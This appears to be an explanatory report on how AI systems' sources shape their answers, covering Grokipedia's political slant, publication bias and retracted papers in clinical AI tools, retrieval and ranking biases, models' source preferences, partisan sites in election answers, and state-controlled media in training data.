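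Grokipedia also had about twice as many citations in total as Wikipedia, which gives each article more chances to include a bad one. But its articles have fewer references relative to their length than Wikipedia's, according to a study of 17,790 pairs of articles summarised in Digital Watch's *Grokipedia articles show selective political divergence from Wikipedia, research finds*.

Of Grokipedia's 100 most-cited sites, 19 are academic, compared with two of Wikipedia's, and Grokipedia relies less on news organisations. This could fill some of the gaps in press coverage. But Grokipedia also cites social networks and other sites with user-written content more often, and 1,050 of its citations link to conversations with Grok.

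Grok rewrote political and disputed subjects more than others. Articles on topics that Wikipedia lists as controversial had an average similarity of 0.73 to their Wikipedia versions, compared with 0.82 for the rest. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026), a study of pages on US politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories, found that Grokipedia largely kept the same actors and relationships between them. The main difference was in Grokipedia's evaluative language, which was more moralised and emphasised conflict more.

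### Which politicians each encyclopedia favours

In a July 2026 audit, Vlahos and colleagues compared articles about 1,394 people who served in governments around the world between 2016 and 2023. Political scientists had already rated the politicians' parties on nine scales, including economic policy, immigration and equality for LGBT people. Four language models then rated each article from −2 (strongly biased against its subject) to +2 (strongly biased in the subject's favour).

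On average, 39.0% of the ratings for Grokipedia were not neutral, compared with 29.7% for Wikipedia. These are shares of ratings, so they do not mean that 39% of Grokipedia's articles are biased. The judges differed widely in how readily they found bias.

| Judge | Grokipedia ratings that found bias | Wikipedia ratings that found bias |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 65.3% |
| Grok 4 | 34.4% | 30.0% |
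| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 20.8% | 13.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 15.9% | 10.3% |

Without Claude's ratings, the averages fall to 23.7% for Grokipedia and 17.9% for Wikipedia, and the gap between them shrinks from 9.2 percentage points to 5.8. But all four judges, including the model from the company that produced Grokipedia, found more bias in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia.

Both encyclopedias were more often too favourable to politicians than too harsh, but they favoured different ones. Wikipedia's articles were more favourable to politicians whose parties support LGBT equality or are open to immigration. Grokipedia most strongly favoured politicians from parties on the economic right. Politicians' ratings were 0.22 points higher for each standard deviation their party was further right on economic policy, with the other eight scales held constant. Grokipedia was also more favourable to politicians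 from parties committed to democratic norms, and less favourable to those whose parties support LGBT equality or women's equality at work.

The largest effect for Wikipedia was 0.08 points. The nine scales and the choice of judge together explained 22% of the variation in ratings for Grokipedia and 6% for Wikipedia, so a politician's ideology seems to matter more in Grokipedia. Even in Grokipedia, an effect of 0.22 points is less than a quarter of the distance between "neutral" and the next rating.

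Nobody has checked these ratings against human judgements. All four judges gave the same rating to only 24% of the articles, although they seldom disagreed about whether an article was for or against its subject. They also judged tone and balance rather than accuracy, so an article that left out a conviction for fraud could still be rated neutral.

Earlier tests found that many language models lean left, so the judges might detect praise for right-wing politicians more easily than praise for left-wing ones. Grok scored slightly to the right in one comparison of models, so its ratings are some evidence against this explanation, but its gap between the encyclopedias was also the smallest. The definition of neutrality may also have given Wikipedia an advantage, because Vlahos and colleagues based it on Wikipedia's rule. When they removed the definition for a sample of 100 pairs, 86% of the ratings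 stayed the same, but models trained on Wikipedia may apply its idea of neutrality even without the definition.

Vlahos and colleagues began with 6,846 politicians whose parties had ratings, but found articles in both encyclopedias for only 1,836, and further checks reduced the sample to 1,394. The results therefore provide little evidence about how the encyclopedias treat obscure politicians, who are less likely to have articles.

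### What changed between versions

Grokipedia has changed since Triedman and Mantzarlis studied version 0.1. Vlahos and colleagues collected articles from version 0.2 in March 2026, and the average article in their sample had shrunk from about 15,500 words to 6,500. The articles may also have lost many citations, so the 2025 figures on sources may no longer apply.

The political pattern was more stable. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compared biographies of US politicians on both sites in February and again in November, after an apparent partial rewrite in March. It used a classifier to estimate whether each sentence sounded as if a conservative or a liberal had written it. In February, 89% of Republicans' biographies sounded more conservative on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, but only 53% of Democrats' did. The average shifts for the same politicians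 were almost identical in November.

Koch and Posztos found that the shift depended on each politician's voting record. The difference in tone between biographies of liberal and conservative members of Congress was about twice as large on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia. The most conservative politicians' biographies sounded more conservative on Grokipedia, and the most liberal politicians' biographies sounded more liberal, which does not fit simple favouritism towards Republicans. Republicans' biographies also showed no additional shift when Musk's political action committee had spent money on their races.

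The two studies measured different things, so this result does not necessarily contradict the finding that Grokipedia favours the economic right. A biography can sound liberal because it describes a senator's liberal positions at length, even if it criticises them. Koch and Posztos acknowledge that their classifier cannot distinguish describing a position from supporting it. In one clear example of framing, Grokipedia called Ohio governor Mike DeWine "a longstanding pro-life advocate" when introducing his signing of an abortion law, while Wikipedia reported only that he had signed it.

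Chatbots that cite Wikipedia or Grokipedia can pick up their errors, but readers can still correct those in Wikipedia. In *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, DiResta and Robertson (2026) reported in August that Grokipedia's review system had been inactive since about 24 April. Readers could still submit corrections, but as far as the researchers could tell, no article had changed in more than three months.

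## Medical literature as a knowledge base

Medical journals are more selective than encyclopedias. Specialists review each paper before it is published, and editors at leading journals reject most submissions. Some companies therefore offer doctors AI tools that answer from this literature instead of the open web. But a collection can mislead even if every paper in it is genuine. A study's result may affect whether a journal publishes it, and papers stay in circulation long after other scientists have discredited or replaced them.

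### What the journals left out about antidepressants

Unpublished studies are usually impossible to count. Antidepressant trials are an exception, because a company that wants US approval for a new drug must report all its mid- and late-stage trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whatever the results. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner and colleagues (2008) used the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants as a complete list of 74 trials with 12,564 patients, and searched the journals for each one.

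| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |
| Total | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

The FDA considered 38 of the 74 trials positive, or 51%. Of the 51 trials published in journals, 48 appeared positive, or 94%. A system that processed every published paper without error would therefore overestimate both how often these drugs succeed in trials and how well they work. The average benefit over a placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data, so the published figure was about a third higher.

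Missing trials only partly explain why 94% of the published trials looked positive. Journals published 97% of the trials the FDA judged positive and 39% of the others. If every paper had agreed with the FDA, 37 of the 51 published trials (73%) would have looked positive. The rise from 73% to 94% came from 11 papers that, in the researchers' opinion, presented a negative or questionable trial as a success. Giving the published negative trials more weight could partly make up for the missing ones, but it can't correct a paper that reports the wrong conclusion. The researchers could not determine whether authors and companies had withheld the missing trials or journals had rejected them.

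*Comparative efficacy and acceptability of 21 antidepressant drugs for the acute treatment* combined 522 trials from an exhaustive search for published and unpublished results, and found that all 21 drugs were more effective than a placebo, mostly by modest amounts. An AI system that relied on the journals would correctly report that antidepressants work but overstate how well.

Reporting has since improved. In a follow-up, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined 30 trials of four drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA had judged 15 of the trials positive, and journals published all of them as positive. Journals openly reported seven of the other 15 (47%), compared with four of 37 (11%) for the older drugs, which the 2008 paper had counted as three of 36. Publication inflated the average benefit by 0.05 standard deviations for the newer drugs, down from 0.10 for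 the older ones.

The improvement was uneven. Turner and colleagues found no reporting bias for the two newest drugs, but companies ran seven trials of vilazodone and only two were positive. None of the other five appeared in a journal, so a system limited to journals would find two trials, both positive.

### Papers that journals have withdrawn

Journals retract papers for fraud or serious error, but a retraction notice doesn't reach earlier copies. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) points out that scholars can miss a retraction if they read an archived copy or a Wikipedia page that relies on the paper. A language model can miss a retraction for the same reasons, and may also have learned the retracted finding from later papers that cite it.

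*Dead Science Walking* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which Thelwall and colleagues had ChatGPT 4o-mini write 6,510 reports on the quality of 217 papers, all of them retracted or otherwise questionable. None of the reports mentioned a retraction or any concern about reliability.

Chatbots also use retracted papers to answer ordinary scientific questions. *AI misuse of retracted literature* tested this with one question for each of 93 retracted papers on stem cells. ChatGPT based its answer on retracted work 74 times, Grok 3 did so 53 times and DeepSeek once. DeepSeek was not necessarily more careful and may have recognized fewer of the papers, since ChatGPT was also the best at identifying the paper behind each question. The rates would be much lower for questions not built around retracted papers.

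Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free tools in mid-2025 on 15 retracted papers, ten of them among the most cited ever and five retracted recently. Each tool had to give an overview of the topic, list relevant articles, summarise the paper, say whether it was retracted and explain why. ChatGPT 5 did best, completing all five tasks correctly for eight papers. Consensus, SciSpace and ScienceOS, which are designed for research, did not complete all five correctly for any paper. SciSpace also included eight of the retracted papers in its topic overviews without a warning, while Microsoft Copilot included two. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that some research tools use databases that their developers seldom update. The tools may have improved since, and the paid versions may already have been better.

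Prestigious journals also publish papers that are later retracted. The 15 papers included Andrew Wakefield's 1998 article in *The Lancet*, which suggested a link between a childhood vaccine and autism, and a trial of the Mediterranean diet from *The New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). The researchers behind the diet trial republished it with corrections and reached much the same conclusion, so a retraction doesn't always mean that a finding is false. A tool that deleted all retracted papers would treat both papers the same way.

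*Dead Science Walking* proposes a score for how well a system handles retractions:

score = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning) / (all papers cited as support)

An answer that cites 20 papers as support, one of them retracted, scores 0.95 even if its main recommendation depends entirely on the retracted paper.

### Formulas that doctors have replaced

Medical knowledge can also become outdated without any retraction. Laboratories estimate kidney function from the level of creatinine, a waste product, in the blood. A widely used formula from 2009 multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black, which raised a result of 18, for example, to about 21. In the United States, patients can generally start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant once their result is 20 or below, so the adjustment alone could delay a transplant. In 2021, a task force of US kidney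 specialists recommended a new formula that ignores race.

In *Large Language Models Propagate Race-Based Medicine*, Omiye and colleagues (2023) asked four chatbots nine questions, five times each, about kidney function, lung capacity and similar topics. All four sometimes repeated discredited claims about race, and their answers to the same question varied. Companies have since replaced these models, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

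For twelve years, papers used the 2009 formula before specialists recommended replacing it. Using it was accepted practice at the time, so journals had no reason to retract those papers. A model that learns from how often statements appear in the literature may therefore favour the older formula, unless it also learns to give recent guidelines more weight.

### Results from a different population

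A research finding that is correct for one group of patients can be wrong for another. Suppose a blood test detects 90% of people who have a disease and gives a false alarm for 5% of those who don't. Researchers study it at a specialist hospital in a rich country, where 20% of the patients tested have the disease. Among 1,000 patients, the test gives 180 correct positive results and 40 false alarms, so a positive result is right 82% of the time.

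At a village clinic, only 1% of patients have the disease. Among 1,000 patients there, the same test gives nine correct positive results and about 50 false alarms, so a positive result is right only 15% of the time. If an AI system tells a doctor at the clinic that the figure is 82%, it is quoting a real paper accurately, but a patient who tests positive there probably doesn't have the disease.

Genetics has a well-documented gap of this kind. In *Clinical Use of Current Polygenic Risk Scores May Exacerbate Health Disparities* (2019), Martin and colleagues reported that about 79% of participants in studies linking genes to traits were of European descent. They also tested scores that add up the effects of many genes to predict traits such as height. Averaged over 17 traits, the scores were about 4.5 times less accurate for people of African ancestry than for those of European ancestry.

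Benchmarks can test for this problem by using local cases and assessing whether the advice suits the setting. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with Kenyan clinicians on 507 scenarios from Kenya. Physicians rated the answers without knowing who or what had written them, using criteria that included accuracy and contextual appropriateness.

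### How clinical AI tools choose their literature

OpenEvidence, a search tool for health professionals, is very widely used. The French-language article *OpenEvidence* (2026) summarises a study in the medical journal JAMA that counted 271 million questions from more than 950,000 US clinicians between January 2024 and June 2026. A third of the questions were about treatment. Depending on the specialty, 35% to 88% fell outside the doctor's own field, where mistakes are harder to notice. Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, and JAMA's publisher licenses content to the company.

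OpenEvidence also has a licence from NEJM's publisher that, according to its announcement, covers everything NEJM and four related publications have released since 1990 (OpenEvidence, 2025). Access to full articles matters because abstracts can mislead. In the antidepressant follow-up, one paper combined two negative trials into a positive result and highlighted it in the abstract. The results of the individual trials first appeared on the fifth page of the results section, so a system that read only abstracts would miss them.

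OpenEvidence's *Why Was This Source Cited?* explains the labels the company attaches to sources. "Highly Relevant" means that its proprietary algorithm rated the source as directly useful for the question, "Top Journal" refers to publications such as *The Lancet* and NEJM, and "New Research" covers the past year. A doctor would not learn about the five missing vilazodone trials from any of these labels. In July 2026, the company added a feature that rates the quality of evidence. *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the feature uses GRADE, an established framework for judging medical evidence. Under GRADE, reviewers should lower their confidence if they suspect publication bias or if the studied patients differ from those in question, but publication bias is hard to detect from published papers alone.

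Outsiders have trouble checking which sources the AI tool OpenEvidence uses. Quinnipiac University's library guide notes that nobody outside the company knows exactly what is in the tool's training data or when new material is added. UBC Wiki's *Open Evidence* quotes a medical librarian, Michelle Kraft, who could not assess the sources because she lacked the identification number that US health professionals use to log in. Open Pharma's *OpenEvidence at ISMPP Annual* raises the question of how summaries can represent all the evidence without access to every journal, and the concern that a preference for guidelines, reviews and large trials could devalue studies of routine care, which may include patients that trials exclude.

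### Whether curated sources give better answers

Curation seems to prevent invented references, a common fault of chatbots. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, checked all 4,979 references that OpenEvidence gave in response to 150 prompts and confirmed none as fabricated. They did not test whether the references supported the answers. A real reference can still accompany a wrong answer. UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) reports that a study of the tool's answers about medications found misread research and a dangerously high dose.

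*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, all with web search switched on. 149 US physicians judged pairs of unlabelled answers to questions in their own specialties. On questions from OpenEvidence's users, the tool's wins exceeded its losses by 25 percentage points for accuracy and 39 points for source quality.

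OpenEvidence conducted the survey itself, and only 1.8% of the 12,000 physicians it contacted responded. Two-thirds of the raters were assigned answers without citations, so they had to judge source quality from the text alone. OpenEvidence also led among physicians who saw the citations and among those who did not use the tool, though its lead was smaller among non-users.

A study by Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone reached the opposite conclusion. Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, reports that GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 beat both OpenEvidence and UpToDate's AI tool on 500 benchmark questions and 100 real questions from physicians. The researchers added the real questions because reviewers had warned that the general models might have seen the benchmark answers in training. On these questions, according to UBC Wiki, the clinical tools did only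 about as well as the AI summaries in Google Search. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, alleging an undisclosed conflict of interest and serious flaws in the method, but Oermann stands by the results.

The choice of questions may explain part of the disagreement. Feng and colleagues point out that the NYU questions came from an organisation's ChatGPT system, while their own came from OpenEvidence, so each kind of tool did better on questions that people had chosen to ask it. However, both studies also used HealthBench, a public set of medical questions, and got opposite results on it. AI models graded the HealthBench answers in the NYU study, while physicians graded them in the study by Feng and colleagues. This difference in grading may not explain the opposite results, because AI judges in the Feng study generally agreed with the physicians about which system was best.

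Neither study isolates the effect of curated literature, because the products also differ in their underlying models, instructions and style. A direct test would ask one model the same questions while changing only the documents it could consult. Extra training on medical text doesn't guarantee an advantage. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, most medical models did no better than several general ones, although the general models were often newer or larger.

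Good sources are also of limited use if a system can't apply them to a patient. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, tested ten systems on Chinese-language material. Each system answered at least 97% of the questions about guidelines correctly. When given real laboratory reports without being told the medical problem, the systems earned only 18% to 45% of the available points. OpenEvidence did best on these reports but came seventh on cases that stated the problem. The systems were particularly poor at stating which rule from the evidence applied to a patient and naming a source for it, earning 17% of the points on average.

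## How retrieval chooses the sources of an answer

Clinical AI tools search a collection that a company has chosen, but a general-purpose chatbot usually searches the open web and picks a few sources from billions of pages. Most of the signals it uses measure how well a page fits the question, not whether the page is accurate.

### From question to citation

Suppose a user asks whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer. A typical system works as follows:

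1. Before anyone asks the question, a crawler copies pages, and another program splits them into passages and stores them in an index, which a computer can search quickly. A page that the crawler never copied cannot appear in the answer.
2. The language model turns the question into one or more search queries, such as "aspartame cancer risk". Its choice of words affects which pages will match.
3. A program called a retriever scores the passages by how closely their words or meaning match the query, and ranks them.
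4. The system gives the model the passages at the top of the ranking, often ten or fewer.
5. The model writes an answer from these passages and from what it learned in training, and chooses which pages to cite.

Small preferences at these steps multiply. Suppose that pages supporting viewpoint A pass three of the steps at rates of 90%, 60% and 70%, and pages supporting viewpoint B at 60%, 40% and 50%. Each rate applies to the pages that passed the previous step. A page for A then reaches the answer 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 37.8% of the time, and a page for B 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 12% of the time. A's page is at most 1.5 times as likely as B's to pass any single step, but 3.15 times as likely to pass all three. Correcting one step would remove only part of this gap. If both kinds of page passed the second step at 60%, B's overall rate would rise to 18%, still less than half of A's.

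The wording of a query may matter less than expected. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) turned contentious questions into opposing statements, such as "Aspartame is safe" and "Aspartame is harmful", and searched Google for both. The two searches returned many of the same pages.

### Ranking by words and by meaning

Keyword ranking scores passages higher when they contain words from the query, and it gives rare words more weight. One common weight is ln(N/(1 + n)), where N is the number of passages in the index and n is the number that contain the word. If an index has a million passages, of which 99 contain "aspartame" and 49,999 contain "cancer", the weights are 9.2 and 3.0, so a passage gains about three times as much from matching "aspartame". A passage about sweeteners and tumours that uses neither word gets no score from them.

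*How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) found no built-in preference for AI-written text in keyword ranking across nine datasets. Keyword ranking favours documents whose vocabulary resembles that of the queries, whoever wrote the documents. The study predicts that people's searches will work less well as more of the text they search comes from AI. Queries written by a chatbot might match such text better than queries written by a person.

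Embedding ranking compares meanings instead. A program turns the query and each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding. It then scores each passage by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding up the results. If each embedding had only two numbers, far fewer than real ones have, a query of (2, 1) would give a passage of (3, 1) a score of 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7 and a passage of (1, 2) a score of 4.

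Developers often train such retrievers on queries for which people have marked a relevant passage, adjusting the retriever until the marked passage scores higher than others. MS MARCO is the most widely used set of these examples. A retriever can learn anything that distinguishes the marked passages from the rest, including their style.

### Whether retrievers favour AI-written text

Dai and colleagues reported that embedding-based retrievers rank text written by language models above human text with the same meaning. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced the result but challenged the idea that all such retrievers share the preference. They took two collections, SciFact and NQ320K, mixed the original passages with rewrites of every passage by the language model Llama 2, and ran test queries on them.

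All four retrievers in the reproduction favoured the AI rewrites, but all four had been trained on MS MARCO. Xion and Nejdl therefore tested other retrievers before and after this training. The table shows how often the first result was the human version of the right passage and how often it was the AI version.

| Retriever and collection | Before: human | Before: AI | After: human | After: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
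| Contriever, SciFact | 27.7% | 22.7% | 24.0% | 31.0% |
| Contriever, NQ320K | 23.5% | 19.6% | 25.9% | 32.5% |
| E5, SciFact | 5.3% | 20.3% | 9.3% | 13.7% |
| E5, NQ320K | 33.2% | 19.7% | 11.2% | 13.3% |

Before the training, Contriever favoured human text in both collections, and E5 favoured it in one. Afterwards, both models favoured AI text in both collections. The E5 result on NQ320K is weaker evidence, because the extra training also halved the number of right answers ranked first. However, the version of E5 that its developers fully trained also favoured AI text in both collections.

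A larger study supports this explanation. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, compared 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. Each of the five trained mainly on relevance labels favoured AI text on all 14 datasets, though not always by a statistically significant margin. General-purpose embedding models gave mixed results, and one, BCE, favoured human text on 12 datasets.

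It is less clear which features of the text cause the preference. Huang and colleagues found that passages marked as relevant in MS MARCO are easier for a language model to predict than other passages, and so is AI-written text. A retriever that learns to reward predictable prose would therefore favour both. But across about 57.6 million pairs of queries and documents, the correlation between predictability and a retriever's score was never stronger than 0.033. Xion and Nejdl also found that predictability explained little. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that predictability captures only part of a text's style. They reduced the preference by balancing the style of relevant and irrelevant training examples, and by removing the part of the embedding associated with these differences in style.

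These experiments did not test commercial search engines' ranking systems. Where the preference exists, though, a website owner could raise a page's rank by having a language model rewrite it, without adding any information.

### Relevance and signs of reliability

Retrieval systems often pass only part of each page to the model. Wan and colleagues, for example, used a retriever to choose the 512 tokens of each page that best matched the question. If a page makes a bold claim in one paragraph and adds a caveat much further down, the model may see only the claim.

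Wan and colleagues then tested which passages swayed language models' answers. They gave a model one passage supporting "Yes" and one supporting "No", told it to use only this text, and recorded which passage its answer agreed with. They paired each passage with at least five opposing ones and tested each pair in both orders. A passage's win rate was the share of these tests in which the model's answer agreed with it.

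The researchers then edited the passages. Adding a first line stating that the text was about the question raised win rates considerably. Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective had little effect or lowered them. Since the retriever had already selected the passages for relevance, relevance counted at both stages, while signs of reliability hardly counted.

The study tested models from 2023, including Llama 2 and GPT-4, which companies have since replaced. GPT-4 was already a partial exception, since its choices did not correlate strongly with how closely a passage matched the question. The models had to answer "Yes" or "No" and did not see web addresses or publication dates, which a current chatbot can use to judge a source.

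### Which sources models favour

Newer studies have added source names and found that they strongly affect what models choose. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on pairs of news stories with the same meaning but different outlets' names. Many of the models, especially the larger ones, consistently favoured some outlets, and these were largely the same across models.

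Khan and colleagues also used real articles about 3,855 events from AllSides, a site that presents reports from the left, centre and right side by side. Each model had to choose one of three articles. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names, the models often chose right-leaning articles that now carried a left-leaning or centrist outlet's name. An instruction not to favour any source did little to reduce this preference and sometimes strengthened it.

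Outlets can differ in both their politics and their reputation for accuracy, so these results do not show which of the two the models favour. Simple word counts do not explain the ranking either. In ten public training corpora, Fox News often appeared in the same documents as the phrase "journalistic standards" but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared with it less often and ranked high.

Some of the preferences are sensible. *The New England Journal of Medicine* won 96% of comparisons when the papers were about health and 19% when they were about computer vision. But matching the source to the subject can mislead. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), people rated the credibility of empty, spiritual-sounding statements at 4.34 on a seven-point scale when a scientist made them and 3.69 when a spiritual leader did. Models favoured the spiritual leader in 10 of 12 combinations of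 model and question format. They rated him much lower when he used the vocabulary of physics, although those statements were just as empty.

A model may also fail to recognise a source it otherwise favours. GPT-4.1 Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time when given the service's name, but only 53% when given its X account name. Khan and colleagues warn that impostors could exploit such mistakes.

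In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 models search the live web for products, hotels and academic papers in response to 4,822 requests. The four most common sites supplied about a quarter of the results in each category. The researchers compared items that met the same requirements, and rotated the order of the results so that position could not explain the choices. Every model favoured some sites and avoided others. All 12 favoured Walmart, but only two favoured Target.

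This preference often outweighed the quality of the match. Song and colleagues looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other and the model chose only one of them. When the worse item came from a favoured site and the better one from a disfavoured site, the median model chose the worse item 68% of the time. With the sites reversed, it chose the worse item 2% of the time. Hiding the sites' names and addresses weakened the preference, and giving the same item a favoured site's label made models choose it more often.

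A site's name may carry useful information that a search result omits, such as how reliably a shop delivers. It fits this explanation that supplying missing information about the items reduced the models' preference for certain sites. But the models sometimes relied on a site's reputation even when the better choice was visible in the results. Within the Qwen and Llama families, newer models had stronger preferences, so the problem may not disappear as models improve.

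### When sources disagree

If retrieved documents contradict each other, the model has to decide which to believe or report the disagreement. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, studied this with invented people, places and organisations, so that the models could not know the answers from training. Each of 13 models saw two tables that differed in one fact, such as a person's date of birth, first without sources and then with a different invented source for each. The researchers measured the effect of the sources as

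effect = P(A with sources) − P(A without sources)

where P(A) is the probability the model gives to the answer in table A. If naming a government agency as the source of table A raises this probability from 50% to 65%, the effect is 15 percentage points.

Most models trusted government agencies most, then newspapers, and then individuals and social media accounts. They also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. When the researchers offered "Can't be answered" as an option, most models seldom chose it, even though nothing in the tables could settle the question. Larger models chose it more often, and two versions of Qwen2.5 gave it a probability of around 50%.

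Repetition could reverse the models' preference for government sources over social media accounts. When two accounts gave the same fact in separate tables, all 13 models favoured it over the government's version, with an average shift of 34 percentage points. A second account might add evidence, but the models also switched when the researchers showed a single account's table twice, which adds none. The average shift was then 30 points. When both accounts were listed as sources of one table, so that the fact appeared only once, the average shift was 6 points and the models still favoured the government's version.

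A press release that a search returns from three websites could therefore outweigh an official record. Removing exact copies would help, but paraphrases could remain. Schuster and colleagues trained a small model to give the same answer with and without repetition. This reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79% and kept at least 72.5% of the original preference between sources. They do not know whether the training would work on real web pages, which differ in style and plausibility as well as in source.

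A retrieved document can also contradict what the model learned in training. Wan and colleagues report that, in earlier research, models largely accepted the document. A system can therefore correct outdated knowledge, but a false page can also replace a fact the model had right. Most of that research used uncontroversial questions and trustworthy passages from Wikipedia, so it provides little evidence of how models respond to a well-written hoax.

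Training matters more when the documents disagree. Models then tend to favour the document that agrees with what they already learned, according to research that Schuster and colleagues cite. If the search returned only a science page, that page might correct the model that learned the myth about lightning from a majority of its training texts. If the search returned one page on each side, the model could repeat the myth because it was more common in the training data.

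### How the biases of the parts combine

The corpus, the retriever and the model can each be biased, so making one of them neutral does not make the answer neutral. In *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025) studied gender and political bias in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), or answering from retrieved documents, using systems built on six language models. They trained 120 versions of the embedding program with different biases and found a roughly linear relationship between the biases of the parts and that of the whole system. The embedding program's influence varied with the model and the task.

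Suppose a system's answers lean 10 points to the left when its retriever is neutral, and each point of bias in the retriever moves the answers by half a point. A retriever that leans 20 points to the right would balance the answers. Kim and colleagues recommend deliberately biasing the retriever in this way over making the embedding program as fair as possible.

The method has drawbacks. A retriever adjusted for one model could overcorrect another model that is more sensitive to the retriever. Answers can also average to zero while leaning left on some questions and right on others. On a factual question, evenly balanced documents may misrepresent the evidence.

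### Partisan sites in election answers

Political groups have set up websites that look like local newspapers but promote one side. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked seven chatbots about the 2026 US midterm elections and published the results in *Politico Magazine* on 25 September. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one such site, and that only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. In 7.7% of the answers, the text mentioned no source except a partisan site.

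ChatGPT cited these sites most often, in 70.8% of its answers, and Grok least often, in 29.2%. With 24 answers per chatbot, a single answer changes the percentage by about four points, so most of the smaller differences between chatbots mean little. NewsGuard's prompts involved 12 sites, six on each side, so the overall rate may not apply to ordinary election questions. NewsGuard sells a browser extension that shows its source ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini, which gives it a commercial interest in the problem.

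Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. The left-leaning networks had published far more during the period, so the difference does not show that the chatbots favoured the left. An answer that cites one of these sites can still be accurate. The main problem is that readers could mistake a campaign's material for independent reporting.

According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026), the US broadcaster NPR asked ChatGPT which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability. ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon, a site whose 16 articles were all about him. A site devoted to one candidate's policies is highly relevant to such a question, and a local race may attract few competing pages. In the investigation, ChatGPT cited the network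 behind the site in 19 responses, about half of the total.

One person's website can also become a frequent source for chatbots' answers. Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, reports that *The Washington Post* tested how often chatbots cited the Ballot Brief, an AI-built website run by one man. ChatGPT cited it in 22% of its answers about the election and Microsoft's Copilot in 75%. Claude at first relied on voter guides from nonprofit organisations, but often linked to the Ballot Brief in a second round of tests.

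Larger audits do not always separate the choice of sources from other faults. In a study reported in Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. It judged that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or source selection, and that nearly 36% contained a factual error. The 90% could include answers that had good sources but failed on accuracy or bias.

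In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots failed less often than search engines and mostly cited state-aligned media at similar rates. Huo (2026) reports in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* that Google's products avoided promoting the sites that ChatGPT cited. Google's products and ChatGPT drew on the same web, so the difference probably came from how they indexed, ranked or selected pages.

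## State media and planted websites

Governments can shape text on the web on a large scale, and that text can reach AI systems in two ways. A government that controls the press influences much of what people publish in its country, and AI companies later collect that text for training, whether or not any official was thinking about AI. A government or a private group can also publish pages specifically to influence chatbots, hoping that developers will train on them or that a chatbot's search will find them.

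### How a controlled press changes a corpus

Suppose journalists in a free country would publish 500 articles that favour the president and 500 that criticise her. Under a controlled press, censors stop 400 of the critical articles, and three newspapers print every favourable one. A crawler then finds 1,500 favourable pages and 100 critical ones, so the favourable share rises from 50% to 94%. If a developer removes the copies, 500 favourable pages and 100 critical ones remain, and the share is still 83% because filtering cannot recover the 400 articles that the censors stopped.

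Text from state outlets is also easy to collect. Waight, Yang and colleagues note in *State media control influences large language models* (2026) that these outlets are often free to read, perhaps because they have avoided the financial losses of news organisations in democracies. Many independent news sites, by contrast, charge readers or block AI crawlers.

Waight and colleagues ran six studies of how state control of the media affects language models, five of them on China. The Chinese Communist Party's Publicity Department sends newspapers scripts to print, so researchers can look for the exact wording. The team gathered 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to such scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of Xi Jinping. They call this material state-coordinated media.

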